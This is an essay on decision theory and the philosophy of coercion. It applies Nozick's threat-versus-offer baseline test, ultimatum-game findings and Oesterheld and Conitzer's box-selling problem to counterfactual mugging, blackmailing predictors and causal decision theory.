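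A temper that flares up at every demand serves you badly. If predictions are 99.99% accurate, it saves you about $900 for each blackmailer you meet, but costs you about $4,949 for each Omega that tosses a coin and about $1,000 for each one that asks only refusers. Even if you never met the last kind, blackmailers would have to be 5.5 times as common as coin-tossing Omegas for the temper to be worth having. At 99% accuracy, it loses you money under all three rules. A temper that responded only to threats by very accurate predictors would be better, but you would need some way to recognise a threat.

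### Is Omega threatening you?

In 1969, the year he wrote about Newcomb's problem, Robert Nozick also published an essay called "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it set the terms for most later work on the subject. It includes a test for telling threats from offers. You compare what the other person says will happen if you refuse with a baseline, which Nozick describes as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat.

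A robber who says he will hurt you if you keep your money is making a threat, because people who keep their money don't normally get hurt. A travel agent who says you won't get a holiday unless you pay is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays.

When Omega asks for your $100 on tails, it says that nothing will happen if you refuse. Refusing would leave you where you would have been if Omega had never come, so the request isn't a threat. It isn't an offer either, since paying gets you nothing at that point. The same is true of the refuser-only request. But the blackmailer says that you will lose $1,000,000, and without her you would have lost nothing.

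These are judgements about the demand alone. To judge the whole arrangement, you can ask whether you would have been better off, ex ante, if the predictor had never existed. A refuser never loses anything to Omega, however badly it predicts, and a payer can expect to gain thousands of dollars in the coin-toss case and about $1,000 in the other. The blackmailer makes payers poorer, and unless she predicts perfectly, she makes refusers poorer too. "Mugging" is therefore a fair name for the payer-only threat but misleading for the case that goes by that name.

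A payer who has just lost $100 on tails may answer that *she* would be better off if Omega had never existed. That is true, as it is of the lottery for everyone who has bought a losing ticket. Her best complaint is that, unlike them, she never agreed to play. But she could have stayed out of the game without losing anything by being someone who refuses to pay, and a robber's victim has no such choice. The story about Bob, who buys you a losing ticket while you are out, originally ends with the question "Is he mugging you?" Bob isn't mugging you, for the same reason that Omega isn't mugging her.

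The two tests give different answers about the termite letter. Its author causes no harm to anyone who refuses, so she makes no threat. But if the chance of termites is 1%, people who would pay are $990 worse off on average than if she didn't exist, even though everything she writes is true.

### What if the baseline is wrong?

The result of Nozick's test depends on the baseline, and philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. In his best-known example, a man who beats his slave every day offers to skip today's beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people see it as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes a similar difficulty with someone who demands payment for rescuing a drowning man. The demand is a threat if people normally rescue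 the drowning and an offer if they normally let them drown.

When the two baselines lead to different answers, Nozick uses whichever the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands a disagreeable task as well. Perhaps the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this too is a threat.

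Suppose Omega has given everyone $1,000 a year for as long as anyone can remember, then announces that it will stop giving money to anyone who would refuse to pay it $100. On Nozick's test this looks like a threat, since refusers lose $1,000 they had come to expect. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would object that a shopkeeper who raises his prices isn't threatening his customers. A second handout, also called *Coercion* (2026), explains that Frankfurt compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without Omega there would have been no $1,000, so by that comparison Omega is still making an offer. However, Frankfurt makes an exception for proposers who exploit someone's dependence on them.

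The baseline matters here only because this Omega has a history of giving money away. In the original problems, Omega deals with each person once. Nobody expects its money, nobody has a right to it, and nobody would get it if Omega didn't exist. Each baseline puts you at $0, and none makes the request a threat.

The blackmailer is harder to classify. *Coercive Offers* gives Steiner's formula, which compares how good it is for you to comply (a), to refuse (b), and never to have received the proposal (n). A proposal is an offer if a > b = n, and a threat if n > a > b. Suppose the blackmailer's program is already running when she writes to you. If she hadn't written, you would have lost $1,000,000 without a chance to prevent it. Then a is −$1,000, while b and n are both −$1,000,000, so her letter counts as an offer, and a generous one.

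That can't be right, because she started the program to have something to sell. Zimmerman describes a case with the same structure, in which an employer stops a starving man on an island from building a boat and then offers him a pittance for his work. Zimmerman thinks the baseline should leave out what the proposer did to trap the other person. If you remove the blackmailer's program as well as her letter, n is $0, and the letter is a threat again. This is a good reason to ask what would have happened if the predictor had never existed, rather than if she had kept quiet.

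A defender of the blackmailer might use a different baseline, from the legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer. He holds that someone threatens you when they propose to leave you worse off than you ought to be, which usually means violating your rights. If the damaging information is true and the public is entitled to it, perhaps you have no right to her silence, and she might not be threatening you. But the effect on you would be the same, and your policy would have the same effect on whether she writes. To choose a policy, you need to know what the predictor does to payers and refusers, but you don't need to decide whether "threat" is the right word.

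### What people resent

Someone might try to judge coercion by the feeling itself, without a baseline. The philosopher Joel Feinberg came close to this by making felt pressure central to whether a proposal coerces someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, awkwardly, an extremely tempting offer could then count as coercion, and so could a threat to pat someone on the back if she were terrified of it.

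Experiments with the ultimatum game give a better idea of what triggers resentment. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who wanted only money would accept any positive amount, but many people reject small shares.

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. Some believed that the other player, who would keep the rest, was choosing the split, and others believed it was random. The first group demanded a little under $3 on average, and the second a little over $1. People were much more willing to give up money when doing so would punish someone.

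In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) always had a person propose the split, but varied the alternative open to that person. The proposer could always keep 8 of 10 points and give the responder 2. The table shows how often responders rejected this split for each alternative.

| What the proposer could have chosen instead | Responders who rejected 2 points out of 10 |
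|---|---|
| 5 points each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| Nothing else | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 9% |

Responders were offered the same 2 points in all four versions. They were most likely to refuse when the proposer could have offered an equal split, and least likely when the only alternative would have given them less. About one in five still refused when the proposer had no choice, so some people evidently dislike the unequal result itself.

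If people respond to predictors in a similar way, which neither experiment tested, their resentment will often be misplaced. Omega's refuser-only request should annoy them a lot, because Omega could have given them $1,000 and is giving it to other people. But the request isn't a threat, and anyone who resents it enough to refuse makes herself one of the people who don't get the money. The coin-toss request should annoy them less, because chance decided whom Omega would ask.

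The feeling can also change while the demand stays the same. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* considered the version in which Omega wants you to murder 15 people. After imagining a world full of people facing similar dilemmas, the commenter felt "substantially less uncomfortable" and concluded that part of the discomfort had been social.

The experiments don't show whether it is rational to reject a small share. The responders in the first row who turned down 2 points ended up with nothing, but as a group, such responders made it unprofitable to offer so little. A proposer who kept 8 points could expect 0.56 × 8, or about 4.5 points, while one who proposed an equal split could expect 5 if everyone accepted it. Keeping 8 would have been the better choice if fewer than 37.5% of responders had rejected it. Frank and Hirshleifer had this protection against low offers in mind. The results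 show that a disposition to reject small shares can be useful, which both sides of the dispute about acts and policies can accept.

### A loss that feels like a good deal

People can lose money without feeling robbed. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what you would do and put $3 in each box she expected you not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and you know all this.

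Whichever box you buy has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. On average you get back 75 cents for your dollar, so the seller makes 25 cents. Followers of EDT and FDT don't buy a box.

A follower of CDT can't change what is already in the boxes, so he asks how likely each one is to be full, without treating his own choice as evidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box and the second. The first is full with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. Buying that box seems to be worth at least ½ × $3 − $1, a gain of 50 cents, so he buys it.

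Once he has paid, he can take his own choice into account, and he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. He could have foreseen this before he paid. If he came back every day for 100 days, he could expect to spend $100 and receive $75, even though each morning the purchase would look like a bargain. He can't detect this loss with Nozick's test, because nothing happens to him if he walks away, but he would be better off if the seller had never existed.

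The mugging makes causal decision theory (CDT) look worse than Newcomb's problem does. Someone who follows CDT and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can say that the predictor never gave him a chance at the million, but in the mugging he hands over a dollar that he already had and could have kept.

The seller needs very little skill at prediction, so the buyer can't count on being too unpredictable for her. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. He expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are easily that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

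A buyer who tossed a coin to choose between the boxes would defeat the original seller, because he would find $3 half the time. But CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss the coin, since he would do so only if he already thought the two boxes equally good. And a seller who could see him toss it might then empty both boxes.

He does worse still if he can think about the sale in advance. Suppose that on Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he can judge that purchase as an outsider would, as an average loss of 25 cents. He can't bind himself to stay away, so he pays the 20 cents. He loses that money for certain, although he could have kept it by refusing both the offer and the boxes.

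A version of CDT that lets him follow the plan he would have made on Monday saves him the 20 cents, because the plan to refuse both offers beats the plan to pay the fee. It doesn't help if the seller makes no offer on Monday and just turns up with her boxes on Tuesday. For that case, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair. The buyer could accept that he has no single probability for each box, and judge each purchase by the least favourable probability he considers reasonable. Each box might well be the one she expected him to buy, so he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
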